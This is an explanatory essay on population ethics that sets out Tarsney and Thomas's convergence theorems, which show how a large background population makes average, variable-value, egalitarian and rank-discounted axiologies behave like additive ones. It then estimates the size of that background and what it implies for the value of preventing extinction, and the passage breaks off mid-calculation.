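# Non-additive axiologies in large worlds: how a background population changes what average and egalitarian views recommend

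## Why it matters whether the value of a world is a sum

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. Having a child is such a choice. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that many decisions about climate policy and contraception are too. To compare the possible results, we need an axiology, a theory of which populations, or which whole worlds, are better than others.

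If the number of people is the same whatever we do, total and average welfare rank outcomes the same way, because the average is the total divided by a constant. The rankings can differ when the number of people varies. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, traces this problem to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who favored the highest total. Many philosophers have since resisted that answer, and some of them deny that the value of a world is a sum.

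Whether the value of a world is a sum appears to affect how much present people should give up to keep humanity from dying out. A future with an enormous number of good lives is enormously valuable if value is a sum, but the number of lives may hardly matter if value is an average. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, argue that the two sides may agree far more in practice than this suggests, because the world contains so many individuals whom our choices do not affect.

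### Sums, averages and the views in between

A welfare subject is any being whose life can go well or badly for it, so animals may qualify as well as humans. The number $w$ measures how well a subject's whole life goes, with zero marking the point at which a life becomes worth living. For the axiologies at issue here, a population $X$ is a list of how many subjects there are at each welfare level, regardless of who they are. Its size is $|X|$ and its average welfare is $\bar{X}$.

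An axiology is additive if it ranks populations by a sum of amounts, each fixed by one individual's welfare alone:

$$V(X) = \sum_{i} f(w_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the welfare of individual $i$, and $f$ is the same function for everybody. The simplest case is total utilitarianism, or totalism, where $f(w) = w$ and value is the sum of everyone's welfare:

$$V_{TU}(X) = \sum_i w_i = |X|\,\bar{X}$$

Totalism implies the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better and much larger population in which every life is barely worth living. Critical-level utilitarianism can avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount $c$, the critical level, for each individual:

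$$V_{CL}(X) = \sum_i (w_i - c) = |X|\,(\bar{X} - c)$$

If $c$ is positive, lives barely worth living make the world worse, and a huge number of them makes it much worse. (Totalism is the case $c = 0$.) This helps only partly, as Greaves notes, because a large enough population barely above the critical level can still be better than any population of excellent lives. Prioritarianism is also additive, but its $f$ rises more slowly as welfare increases, so a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms.

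Average utilitarianism replaces the sum with the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, anywhere:

$$V_{AU}(X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i w_i = \bar{X}$$

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because a population of barely good lives has a barely positive average however large it is. Grill also finds the view attractive because a high average means that many people must be living well, whereas a vast total may come from people flourishing or merely from there being very many people. The view still has few defenders, though Tarsney and Thomas name the economist John Harsanyi as one.

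Other non-additive views have more supporters. Variable value views, which Thomas Hurka introduced in the 1980s, multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises and then levels off. They are therefore close to totalism for small populations and close to averaging for large ones. Egalitarian views, as the term is used here, either count inequality between people as bad in itself or weight each person's welfare by their rank in the population. They differ from prioritarianism because whether a gain reduces inequality depends on how well off everyone else is.

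An axiology is separable if its ranking of $X$ and $Y$ never depends on who else exists. That is, for any further population $Z$, $X + Z$ is better than $Y + Z$ exactly when $X$ is better than $Y$. Every additive axiology is separable, since the members of $Z$ contribute the same amount to both sides and cancel out. The average view is not separable, because adding $Z$ can change which average is higher. For example, one person at welfare 10 has a higher average than two people at 9, but if we add two people at welfare 0 to each population, the averages become 3.3 and 4.5, and the order reverses. A few exotic axiologies are separable without being additive (some give infinite priority to the worse off), but each of the views just described is either both or neither.

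### Ten billion people and three options

Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the practical difference with a stylised case. There are $10^{10}$ people, all at welfare 1. We can do nothing, raise everyone to welfare 2, or leave the existing people as they are and add $n$ new people at welfare 1.5.

Under totalism, improving the lives of everyone who already exists is worth $10^{10}$ units of welfare, and adding $n$ new people is worth $1.5n$. Adding people is better once $n$ passes about 6.7 billion, and its lead grows without limit as $n$ increases. Tarsney set $n$ at $10^{32}$ in a seminar talk on *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*. At that size, the gain from adding people is more than $10^{22}$ times the gain from improving existing lives.

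On average utilitarianism, raising everyone lifts the average from 1 to 2. Adding people lifts it to

$$\frac{10^{10} + 1.5n}{10^{10} + n}$$

which is above 1 but below 1.5 for every $n$. With ten billion newcomers the average is 1.25. With $10^{32}$ of them it is a hair under 1.5. Multiplying the newcomers by $10^{22}$ has merely doubled the gain, which is still less than half of what we could achieve by improving existing lives. So raising everyone is the better option however large $n$ is.

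Additive axiologies need not favour adding people. With a critical level of 2, each newcomer in this example lowers the value of the world by half a unit, so adding $10^{32}$ of them makes the world vastly worse. On all additive views, the gain or loss from adding people rather than doing nothing grows in proportion to $n$, unless the critical level is exactly 1.5, in which case the newcomers contribute nothing.

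### The argument from the size of the future

This proportionality underlies the best-known case for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future largely settle what we ought to do in the most important choices. In the first version of *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) reduce the case to a schema they call the argument from astronomical scale. One thing affects far more welfare subjects than another, so we can do far more for the value of the world by attending to the first. For the longtermist, the first is the long-run course of civilisation and the second is the ordinary events of the next century.

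The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that a civilisation which settled the stars could support at least $10^{32}$ human lives of a century each. Suppose those lives would be good, and that some precaution would lower the chance of losing them by one in a billion billion ($10^{-18}$). If we weigh outcomes by their probability, then under totalism the precaution is worth as much as $10^{14}$ good lives, ten thousand times the number of people in the example above. Even if Bostrom's figure is a million times too high, the precaution is still worth as much as a hundred million good lives.

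On an additive axiology, the amount of present welfare worth sacrificing to prevent an existential catastrophe rises in proportion to the number of people whose existence is at stake, provided that their lives would add value. This is why longtermists pay attention to existential catastrophes. Tarsney and Thomas use the term for any event that drastically reduces the size of the future population, which includes a permanent collapse to small numbers as well as extinction.

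Rejecting additivity seemed to block the argument at this point. If the newcomers added to the ten billion people at welfare 1 are the future generations who will exist if humanity survives, then on average utilitarianism their existence can raise the value of the world by at most half a unit, no matter how many there are. Guaranteeing their existence is worth less than a one-unit improvement for the present generation, and a $10^{-18}$ chance of securing it is worth almost nothing. Someone who found totalism implausible could therefore regard the astronomical numbers as irrelevant.

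Not every argument for longtermism is open to this reply. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a version that they think survives several changes of population ethics. As Southan (2022) explains it, they can hold the size of the future population roughly fixed and look for ways to raise its average well-being. Total and average views rank outcomes the same way when population size is fixed, so additivity matters little there. It matters more for preventing extinction, because the main effect of doing so, on the usual account, is that a very large number of people get to exist.

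### Ancient Egyptians and the background population

Average utilitarianism counts the dead as well as the living, because if it averaged only over survivors, killing anyone with below-average welfare would raise the average. Derek Parfit's remedy was to count everyone who ever lives. The victim then stays in the population, so losing the good years they would have had lowers total welfare while the number of people stays the same.

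McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, found this remedy cogent but noted that if everyone who ever lives counts, whether someone should have a child today depends partly on how many people there were in the Stone Age and how well they lived. McMahan could not see why that should be relevant. Parfit made the same point using the ancient Egyptians in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and philosophers have since called it the Egyptology objection. A child with a welfare of 5 would make the world better if the average among everyone else who ever lives is 4, but worse if it is 6. Grill points out the absurd consequence that an archaeological discovery could show that a life we had thought made the world better actually made it worse.

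Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, trace the problem to the failure of separability, but they do not think every such failure is equally bad. The view that inequality between members of one community matters also violates separability, because it makes the welfare of a child's future neighbours relevant to whether the child should exist. This may be wrong, but it is not bizarre in the way that considering the welfare of ancient Egyptians is.

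Grill's solution is to average welfare within each period of births, such as a year, and then add up the averages. The ancient Egyptians then no longer affect today's calculation. Tarsney and colleagues reply that a woman in ancient Mesoamerica deciding whether to have a child would still have to consider the welfare of her contemporaries in Egypt. They also show that the view can favour a change that harms everyone. Suppose two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in one period, and a third, with welfare 11, in the next. The two averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. Now suppose the person at 21 is born in the later period instead, and all three people are one unit worse off. The averages become 30 and 15, and the sum rises to 45. This seems a serious flaw to accept in order to exclude the Egyptians from today's calculation.

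Besides the Stone Age example, McMahan's essay contains a less famous one that points toward what Tarsney and Thomas later proved. Since nobody knows the welfare of everyone who has ever lived, an average utilitarian might count only the people whose welfare is on record. Imagine a choice between adding 100,000 people at level 5 and adding 1,000 people at level 50. If the records cover 10,000 living people, all at level 1, adding the small group gives the higher average, 5.45 against 4.64. If the records also cover a million people from the recent past, all at level 1, adding the large group gives the higher average, 1.36 against 1.05. McMahan presented the reversal as evidence that such shortcuts are arbitrary, but including the extra million people also moved the verdict from the group with the higher average welfare to the group with the higher total.

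Tarsney and Thomas derive a practical result from this embarrassing dependence on outsiders. They divide the world's population into two parts. The background population, $Z$, consists of the welfare subjects that exist, at the same welfare levels, whichever option we choose. It includes past humans and animals, any aliens in distant galaxies, and present or future individuals whom the choice doesn't affect. The foreground population, $X$ or $Y$, is the part that differs between the options. On a separable axiology, we can ignore $Z$. On a non-additive axiology of the kinds described above, $Z$ can determine which option is better. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if $Z$ is large enough, many of these axiologies rank the options the same way some additive axiology does. They call this agreement convergence.

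If the actual background population is that large, average utilitarians can no longer dismiss the size of the future so easily. Having to count the Egyptians' welfare seemed like a reason to abandon the view, but it would then be part of a reason for its adherents to care about extinction. Carl Shulman sketched much the same argument, without the theorems, in a 2014 blog post, as Tarsney and Thomas acknowledge.

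Tarsney and Thomas first released *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* in September 2020 as Working Paper 9-2020 of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford where both then worked. They opened that version with longtermism and claimed only that the background is substantially larger than the present and near-future human population. By April 2022, in version 3.0, they thought it plausible that the background exceeds even the entire population our actions could ever affect. *Ergo* published the final version in volume 11 in 2024. That version extends convergence from which option is better to how much better it is, which matters when the options carry risk. The definitions and results given here follow the 2024 text.

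## What the convergence theorems prove

The blog post in which Carl Shulman anticipated the argument in 2014 rests on a short calculation. Suppose that $p$ individuals exist whatever we do, and that we add $n$ lives whose average welfare is $w$ higher than theirs. The average across everyone then rises by

$$\frac{wn}{n+p}$$

As long as $n$ is small compared with $p$, this is close to $wn/p$, so doubling the number of new lives nearly doubles the gain. For example, if $p$ is ten trillion and $w$ is 1, ten billion new lives raise the average by 0.000999, and twenty billion raise it by 0.001996. The gains level off only as $n$ approaches and passes $p$. Ten trillion new lives raise the average by 0.5, a hundred trillion raise it by 0.91, and no number can raise it by a full unit. When the possible additions are all small beside the background, an average utilitarian therefore has to treat the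 number of new lives much as an additive view does.

### Two kinds of agreement

Tarsney and Thomas make "much as" precise with two definitions. Ordinal convergence concerns which option is better. Take an axiology $A$, an additive axiology $A'$, and a type of background population, such as all those with average welfare $c$. $A$ converges ordinally with $A'$, relative to that type, if for any foreground populations $X$ and $Y$, every large enough $Z$ of that type satisfies

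$$X \succ_{A'} Y \;\Rightarrow\; X+Z \succ_{A} Y+Z$$

where $\succ$ means "is better than". Someone who accepts $A$, and knows that the background is large enough and of the right type, can then compare $X$ and $Y$ using $A'$.

This relation is fairly weak. How large the background must be depends on $X$ and $Y$, so no single size guarantees agreement about every choice. The implication also runs only one way, so if $A'$ ranks $X$ and $Y$ equally, nothing follows about $A$. For example, suppose the background average is 0 and we can add either one person at welfare 10 or two people at welfare 5. Totalism ranks the two additions equally. Average utilitarianism favours adding the single person however large the background is, because the same total welfare is then divided among one fewer person.

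Every axiology therefore converges with a trivial one on which no population is better than any other. Tarsney and Thomas avoid such empty results by considering only limits that satisfy the Pareto principle (raising anyone's welfare makes the world better, other things equal).

Cardinal convergence concerns how much better one option is than another. Let $V$ be the value function for $A$. For any populations $X_1, Y_1, X_2, Y_2$, the ratio

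$$\frac{V(X_1+Z) - V(Y_1+Z)}{V(X_2+Z) - V(Y_2+Z)}$$

must come as close as we like to the same ratio on $A'$ as $Z$ grows (leaving aside cases where the denominator on $A'$ is zero). The definition uses ratios because the absolute differences may vanish. In a vast world, nothing we do moves the average by much, but one act can still move it a thousand times as far as another. The ratios don't settle which option is better, since reversing every difference leaves them all unchanged, so Tarsney and Thomas prove both kinds of convergence.

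### Average utilitarianism

Theorem 1 states that average utilitarianism converges, ordinally and cardinally, with critical-level utilitarianism, where the critical level is the average welfare of the background. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. If $Z$ has average welfare $c$, adding $X$ changes the average by

$$\frac{|X|\bar{X} + |Z|c}{|X|+|Z|} - c \;=\; \frac{|X|(\bar{X}-c)}{|X|+|Z|} \;=\; \frac{V_c(X)}{|X|+|Z|}$$

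where $V_c$ is critical-level value with level $c$. This is Shulman's formula in different letters. Adding $X$ therefore gives a higher average than adding $Y$ exactly when

$$\frac{V_c(X)}{|X|+|Z|} > \frac{V_c(Y)}{|Y|+|Z|}$$

The numerators are the critical-level values. The denominators differ only because $X$ and $Y$ may differ in size, and that difference matters less and less as $|Z|$ grows. If $V_c(X) > V_c(Y)$, cross-multiplying and rearranging shows how large the background has to be:

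$$|Z| > \frac{|X|V_c(Y) - |Y|V_c(X)}{V_c(X) - V_c(Y)}$$

The numerator on the right equals $|X||Y|(\bar{Y}-\bar{X})$. If $X$ has both the higher average and the higher critical-level value, the threshold is negative and the two views agree whatever the size of $Z$. The size of the background population affects whether they agree only when the critical-level view favours the option with the lower average.

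McMahan's example of the incomplete records fits the formula. Everyone on record is at level 1, so the critical level is 1. The group of 100,000 is then worth 400,000, and the group of 1,000 is worth 49,000. The threshold is a background population of a little over 12,820 people. The smaller set of records has slightly fewer people than that, and the larger set has far more.

The same calculation reverses the averagist verdict on the three options from the previous section, where we could raise ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 or add $n$ new people at 1.5. Suppose there are also $|Z|$ background lives at welfare 0. The critical level is then 0, and adding people has the higher average once

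$$|Z| > \frac{10^{20} + (5 \times 10^{9})\,n}{1.5n - 10^{10}}$$

The threshold applies only if $n$ is above about 6.7 billion, so that adding people gives the higher total. If $n$ is ten billion, the threshold is 30 billion. As $n$ grows, it falls towards 3.3 billion, a third of the number of people in the example. This is because 3.3 billion lives at welfare 0 lower the improved population's average from 2 to 1.5, which is also the average that a very large number of newcomers would produce.

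The average view needs a far larger background population to agree with totalism about how much better one option is than to agree about which option is better. In the seminar version of the example, Tarsney and Thomas use a background of ten trillion and let $n$ be $10^{32}$. If the background lives are at welfare 0, adding people raises the average about 1,500 times as much as improving existing lives does. On totalism, the factor is about $10^{22}$. The average view ranks the options as totalism does in this case, but the background would have to be much larger than $10^{32}$ before the two views agreed closely on the size of the gap.

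Under Theorem 1, average utilitarians in a large world become totalists only if the background average is 0. If it is 2, adding people at 1.5 counts as making the world worse. If it is −1, adding people at −0.5 counts as an improvement, although their lives are not worth living. In the 2020 version, Tarsney and Thomas warn that their arguments are "not necessarily good news for total utilitarians", because additive views with different critical levels can disagree sharply about what to do.

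### Variable value views

In the simpler form of a variable value view, value is $\bar{X}g(|X|)$, where $g$ never decreases, rises ever more slowly and stays below some ceiling. A more general form, $h(\bar{X})g(|X|)$, also applies a smooth increasing function $h$ to the average. Both forms converge with critical-level utilitarianism, again with the background average as the critical level (Theorem 2).

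Adding $X$ to a large background changes both the average and the size of the population. The change in $g$ shrinks faster than the change in the average, since $g$ has almost stopped rising, and what remains is proportional to $V_c(X)$. (The proof divides by the slope of $h$ at $c$, so it assumes that this slope is not zero.)

Theorem 2 comes without a general threshold, because $g$ can stay almost proportional to population size for as long as we like. For example, let $g(n) = nK/(n+K)$ for some large number $K$. The value of a world is then

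$$\frac{K \cdot \text{total welfare}}{n+K}$$

This ranks worlds by the average they would have if each contained $K$ extra people at welfare 0. With a background of size $|Z|$ and average $c$, an extra life improves the world if its welfare exceeds

$$\frac{c\,|Z|}{|Z|+K}$$

Let $K$ be $10^{20}$ and $c$ be 5. With $10^{13}$ background lives, the effective critical level is 0.0000005, so the view is still totalist for practical purposes. With $10^{23}$, it is 4.995. A defender of the view can choose any $K$, however large, but a larger $K$ means that convergence requires a larger background population.

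Tarsney and Thomas also prove that if totalism and average utilitarianism both rank one population above another, so does every view of the simpler form, $\bar{X}g(|X|)$. The threshold from Theorem 1 therefore still applies to these views whenever totalism and the limiting critical-level view favour the same option. In the three-option example with a background at welfare 0, totalism and the limiting view are the same, so 3.3 billion background lives are enough for these views too when $n$ is very large. This guarantee does not extend to the more general form.

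### Egalitarian views

Prioritarianism, being additive already, needs no convergence theorem. It matters here because many egalitarian views converge with some version of it.

Theorem 3 covers views that subtract a penalty for inequality, $I(X)$. In the totalist version the penalty grows with the population, and in the averagist version it does not:

$$V(X) = |X|\bar{X} - |X|I(X) \qquad \text{or} \qquad V(X) = \bar{X} - I(X)$$

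The penalty must depend only on the proportion of people at each welfare level, and must vary smoothly with those proportions. The background population's average welfare is no longer enough, so the theorem holds its whole welfare distribution, $D$, fixed as the population grows. Each such view then converges with an additive axiology whose function $f(w)$ is the rate at which value changes as we mix a tiny proportion of people at welfare $w$ into $D$.

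A relatively small foreground barely alters the distribution, so its effect on inequality is very nearly the sum of the effects its members would have individually. If the original view satisfies the Pareto principle, $f$ never decreases. If it also holds that transferring welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, never makes things worse, then $f$ never gets steeper as welfare rises, which is characteristic of prioritarianism.

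Theorem 4 gives $f$ for a particular measure of inequality, the mean absolute difference $MD(X)$, which is the average gap in welfare between two people drawn at random. The totalist version of the view is

$$V(X) = |X|\bar{X} - \alpha\,|X|\,MD(X)$$

where $\alpha$, a number between 0 and ½, sets how much inequality matters. To find the limit, add one person at welfare $w$ to a background of $N$ people. Write $MD(w,D)$ for the newcomer's average distance from the background and $MD(D)$ for the average distance within it. The sum of all gaps, counting each pair in both directions, rises from $N^2MD(D)$ to $N^2MD(D) + 2N\,MD(w,D)$. The penalty is $\alpha$ times this sum divided by the size of the population, so it grows by

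$$\alpha\,\frac{N}{N+1}\,\bigl(2MD(w,D) - MD(D)\bigr)$$

As $N$ increases, the fraction $N/(N+1)$ approaches 1. The newcomer also adds $w$ to total welfare, so the limiting contribution is

$$f(w) = w - 2\alpha\,MD(w,D) + \alpha\,MD(D)$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.25 and that half the background is at welfare 0 and half at 10. Two people drawn at random are at the same level half the time and ten units apart otherwise, so $MD(D)$ is 5. Anyone between 0 and 10 is also five units from the background on average, which makes $f(w) = w - 1.25$ in that range. Outside the range, $MD(w,D)$ changes with $w$, and the formula gives:

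| Welfare of the new person | $f(w)$ | Value of one more unit of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | $1.5w - 1.25$ | 1.5 |
| Between 0 and 10 | $w - 1.25$ | 1 |
| Above 10 | $0.5w + 3.75$ | 0.5 |

A gain to someone below 0 counts three times as much as an equal gain to someone above 10. Prioritarians want this pattern, but the background population determines where the weight changes, regardless of how good a life at 0 or 10 is. Adding a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds 1.25, so adding a life between 0 and 1.25 makes the world worse even though that life is worth living.

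The background average in this example is 5, so the critical level can differ from the background average, unlike under average utilitarianism. The averagist version, $\bar{X} - \alpha MD(X)$, has the same slopes, but its critical level in this example is 5. Above the highest welfare level in the background, the slope is always $1 - 2\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be below ½ for raising the welfare of the best off to make the world better.

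Theorem 5 concerns another averagist view, which transforms each person's welfare by an increasing function $\phi$ that gives diminishing weight to further gains, averages the results, and then reverses the transformation. The limit is a prioritarian view with $f(w) = \phi(w) - \phi(m)$, where $m$ is the value the original view gives to the background. Suppose that welfare cannot be negative, that $\phi$ is the square root, and that half the background is at 0 and half at 100. The average of the square roots is 5, so $m$ is 25. An extra life is an improvement if its welfare is above 25, even though the ordinary average is 50.

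### Rank-discounting and the Snobbish Conclusion

Rank-discounted views line people up from worst off to best off and give less weight to those further up the line. If $X_k$ is the welfare of the $k$th worst-off person, value is

$$V(X) = \sum_{k=1}^{|X|} a_k X_k$$

where the weights $a_k$ are positive and never increase. With a fixed number of people, such views can rank outcomes exactly as views with an inequality penalty do, but the two families come apart when numbers vary. What happens in a large world depends on whether the weights fall towards zero.

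In the bounded form, the weights level off at some positive number $L$. This form converges with totalism (Theorem 6) if nobody in the foreground is worse off than the worst-off people in the background and the weights eventually fall at a slowing rate. Everyone in the foreground then ranks above, or level with, a huge number of background people, so each foreground person's weight is close to $L$. Adding people also moves those who are better off to later ranks, which have lower weights, but the total loss from this tends to zero because the weights have almost stopped falling. The limit is therefore totalism whatever the background average. The restriction on the foreground matters because someone worse off than everyone else always ranks first and keeps the full weight $a_1$.

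The geometric form is the one exception among the views that Tarsney and Thomas examine. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, proposed it for problems such as climate policy, where the choice affects how many people will live. The weights are powers of a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(X) = \sum_{k=1}^{|X|} \beta^k \bigl(u(X_k) - u(c)\bigr)$$

where $u$ is an increasing function and $c$ a critical-level parameter. Tarsney and Thomas simplify this to $\sum \beta^k X_k$. The weights sum to less than $\beta/(1-\beta)$ however many people there are, so adding people at a given level can only ever have a limited effect. The view thereby avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion that, for any population of terrible lives, some population of lives worth living is worse. Critical-level views always imply one or the other. Asheim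 and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, present rank-discounting as a way between letting the single worst-off person decide everything and letting sufficiently numerous better-off people do so.

If $N$ background people stand between two foreground people in the line, the better-off one has at most $\beta^N$ times the weight of the other, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. No additive view that satisfies the Pareto principle gives the better-off person so little relative weight.

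Theorem 7 shows that the limit is critical-level leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worse off. To compare two populations, we add people at the critical level to the smaller one until the sizes match, line up both from worst off to best off, and find the first position where they differ. The population with the higher welfare at that position is better. The view is separable, but it can't be represented by assigning each person a single real number and adding these up, so Tarsney and Thomas prove only ordinal convergence. The theorem requires the background to have a welfare level between any two levels that occur in the foreground, as well as one below them all and one above them all.

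In this limit, the critical level, above which an extra life is an improvement, is the highest welfare level in the background. Asheim and Zuber had already noted that when some people are above $c$, the critical level lies between $c$ and the welfare of the best-off person. A new person ranks below everyone better off and so reduces the weight that each of them gets. In a large enough background, this loss outweighs the contribution of nearly any new life below the highest welfare level.

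A small example shows how quickly this happens. Let $\beta$ be 0.9 and let the background be $N$ people at welfare 100. Adding one person at 99 changes the value of the world by

$$-0.9 + 90 \times 0.9^{N}$$

which is negative once $N$ reaches 44. Now suppose that we also add people at welfare 1,000. They come at the end of the line, and even an endless supply of them contributes no more than $8{,}100 \times 0.9^N$. Once $N$ reaches 87, that is too little to make up for the one person at 99.

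Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion: in some circumstances, adding one life just below the best in the background is so bad that no number of even better lives can compensate. "This seems crazy to us," they write. They could understand it if the view opposed all new lives, or objected to lowering the average or increasing inequality, but neither explanation works. If the example also includes a billion people at welfare 1, below everyone else, adding the person at 99 now raises the average but still makes the world worse, and lives at 1,000 still cannot compensate.

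Someone who likes the geometric view could choose a $\beta$ much closer to 1. If $\beta$ is one part in a trillion below 1, lives at 1,000 in the example fail to compensate only once there are about 35 trillion people at welfare 100. But for any fixed $\beta$, the problem still arises if the background is large enough.

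## How large the background is, and what that does to the value of preventing extinction

The convergence theorems matter in practice only if the background is large, and its size depends on the choice. A decision about one hospital leaves nearly everyone who ever lives in the background. A decision that could end humanity leaves out the whole human future. To measure the background for a given choice, Tarsney and Thomas look only at numbers, not at who the individuals are. At each welfare level $w$, the background contains the smallest number of subjects that any of the options $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ would produce:

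$$Z(w) = \min_i X_i(w)$$

If one policy leads to 500 people at welfare 3, and another to 700 entirely different people at the same level, the background includes 500 people at that level. Future people can therefore be part of the background even when our choices determine which of them are born.

### Humans and animals of the past

The past is the easiest part of the background to count, since nothing we do can change it. About $10^{11}$ humans have ever lived, and fewer than $10^{10}$ are alive today. Animals add far more. There are at least $10^{11}$ wild mammals now. Tarsney and Thomas assume that there have been as many at every moment since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that one in ten dies each year:

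$$10^{11} \times 0.1 \times (6.6 \times 10^{7}) = 6.6 \times 10^{17}$$

For vertebrates, most of which are fish, they assume $10^{13}$ alive at a time over 500 million years. The same calculation gives $5 \times 10^{20}$. If some invertebrates are welfare subjects too, the total is higher.

A death rate of one in ten implies a life expectancy of about ten years, which is much too long for most small animals, many of which die in infancy. In the seminar version, Tarsney and Thomas gave $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ mammals and $5 \times 10^{22}$ vertebrates, which imply death rates ten times higher for mammals and a hundred times higher for vertebrates. The published numbers are smaller because they are based on the more cautious death rate of one in ten, not because of new evidence about animals.

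Judging by the total weight of wild mammals, animal numbers today are probably low by historical standards. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s. Nature Asia reports from the same study that this has since fallen by more than half, and Our World in Data puts the decline over the last 100,000 years at roughly 85%. Weight is an imperfect guide to numbers, however, because one large whale weighs as much as millions of mice, so losing the whales hardly changes the number of mammals.

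The vertebrate figure may instead be too high. According to Stanford's *New study shows how biomass changed over 500 million years*, the total mass of marine organisms has generally risen over that period, so there may have been fewer than $10^{13}$ vertebrates in the early part of it. Even if the true average were $10^{12}$, the total would be $5 \times 10^{19}$.

How the past population compares in size with the future one depends on what humanity does. If ten billion people live in each century for the next billion years, roughly until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, there will be $10^{17}$ future people, and past mammals alone outnumber them by more than six to one. But if humanity settles other star systems and creates digital minds, Bostrom estimates $10^{52}$ future lives, each lasting a subjective century. The number of animals in Earth's history is negligible by comparison.

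### Life beyond our reach

Only life elsewhere in the universe could supply a background larger than $10^{52}$. Because space is expanding, we could reach at most about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe contains about 400 billion, and the universe as a whole is at least 7.7 times larger than the observable part, which makes it at least 154 times larger than the part we could reach. In a revision of the working paper, Tarsney and Thomas conclude that more than 99% of any life elsewhere is probably out of reach, and so in the background of every choice we make. If civilisations like ours are common, the combined population of those we cannot affect will be far larger than ours, however much ours grows.

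The argument needs other civilisations to be common. If civilisations are so rare that a region the size of ours has less than a 1 in 154 chance of containing one, a universe of the minimum size may well contain only us. Tarsney and Thomas take no stance on whether there is life elsewhere, and are much less confident in this part of the background population than in the part made up of past animals.

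The universe may also be infinite and contain infinitely many welfare subjects. An average utilitarian who can affect only a finite part of it would then seem to be at the limit already, and should agree exactly with the critical-level view. But an infinite population has no ordinary average. One could take the average within an ever-growing region, as Tarsney and Thomas note, but this works only if the average converges to the same value wherever the region starts.

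### Counting small animals for less

Most of the animals in these estimates are small and simple, and an average utilitarian might count a mouse as less than a full member of the population. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of one-fiftieth for a mouse. A mouse at welfare 10 would then count in the average as one-fiftieth of a subject at welfare 10.

If we treat every past mammal as a mouse, Kagan's weight reduces the mammalian background to about $10^{16}$. Humans have roughly 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as mice, so weighting by neurons instead reduces it to $2.3 \times 10^{14}$. Weighting by lifespan as well, with ten years for an animal and a hundred for a human, leaves $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, which is still more than a thousand times the number of people alive. The lifespan-weighted figure also does not depend on the guess about death rates, because if animals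 die sooner, there are more of them but each counts for less.

Tarsney and Thomas also object to the weights on ethical grounds, because such weights conflict with giving equal consideration to everyone's welfare. In the 2020 version they add that a plausible principle for discounting animals would probably discount some humans too. Someone who accepts that implication, or who leaves animals out altogether, can still count the $10^{11}$ humans of the past, who outnumber the living by about ten to one. That is a large enough background for many everyday choices, but it is tiny beside a future population of $10^{17}$.

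### Counting only what we can still affect

A more radical proposal is to ignore the past and the inaccessible parts of the universe when making decisions. Under what Bostrom calls a causal domain restriction, an agent applies the correct axiology only to the population in their causal future, the region their signals could reach. This would exclude the ancient Egyptians and distant aliens whose welfare we have no way of learning.

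Tarsney and Thomas reply that the restriction gives up much of what makes consequentialism attractive. If an act would make the world better, that is an obvious reason to do it. It is harder to see why we should improve our own causal future if this makes the world as a whole worse. This reply may not persuade someone who already finds it absurd that the Egyptians should matter.

Their next reply, which they credit to Wlodek Rabinowicz, is harder to dismiss. Suppose A and B are both average utilitarians who accept the restriction. A acts first and must create either one person at welfare 0, who will be dead by the time B acts, or one person at −1, who will live later. B then creates either three people at welfare 5 or one at 6. B's average excludes anyone who has already died.

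| A creates | B creates | Average as A sees it | Average as B sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One early life at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One early life at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One later life at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One later life at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If A creates the early life at 0, B will choose the one person at 6, which gives A an average of 3. If A creates the later life at −1, B will choose the three people at 5, which gives A an average of 3.5. A therefore creates the later life. Both agents would have preferred the early life followed by three people at 5, but they cannot bring this about even though they share a theory and know all the facts. Without the restriction, B would also count the early life, and the problem would disappear.

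The remaining reply is that our causal future contains a large background of its own. Most choices will barely change how many wild animals live at each welfare level over the next century, and a cautious estimate of their number is $10^{12}$ mammals or $10^{14}$ vertebrates. Most humans are in the background too, because the lives of nearly everyone on Earth will go about equally well whether we spend a million dollars on bed nets or on reducing the risk of extinction.

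This reply works well for a million-dollar donation but less well for extinction. Some catastrophes that would kill all humans would also kill most large animals, so those animals would not be in the background. The reply is also weaker if we combine the restriction with the weights for neurons and lifespan. The $10^{12}$ mammals of the next century then count as only about 35 million humans, far fewer than the people now alive. Someone who accepts both proposals can therefore resist convergence when the choice is between the welfare of the whole present generation and the survival of humanity.

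### How much welfare a lower risk is worth

To see what these numbers imply, suppose that the current generation, $C$, has average welfare $w$. A future population, $F$, will exist only if we avoid an existential catastrophe, which has probability $p$. The background, $Z$, exists either way. The average welfare in the world is then

$$A_0 = \frac{|C|w + |Z|\bar{Z}}{|C|+|Z|} \qquad \text{or} \qquad A_1 = \frac{|C|w + |Z|\bar{Z} + |F|\bar{F}}{|C|+|Z|+|F|}$$

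with and without the catastrophe, respectively. Tarsney and Thomas assume that we should maximise the expected value, $pA_0 + (1-p)A_1$. Now suppose we lower the risk by a tiny amount $\delta p$, and pay for it by lowering the average welfare of the current generation by $\delta w$. The lower risk is worth $(A_1 - A_0)\,\delta p$. The sacrifice costs

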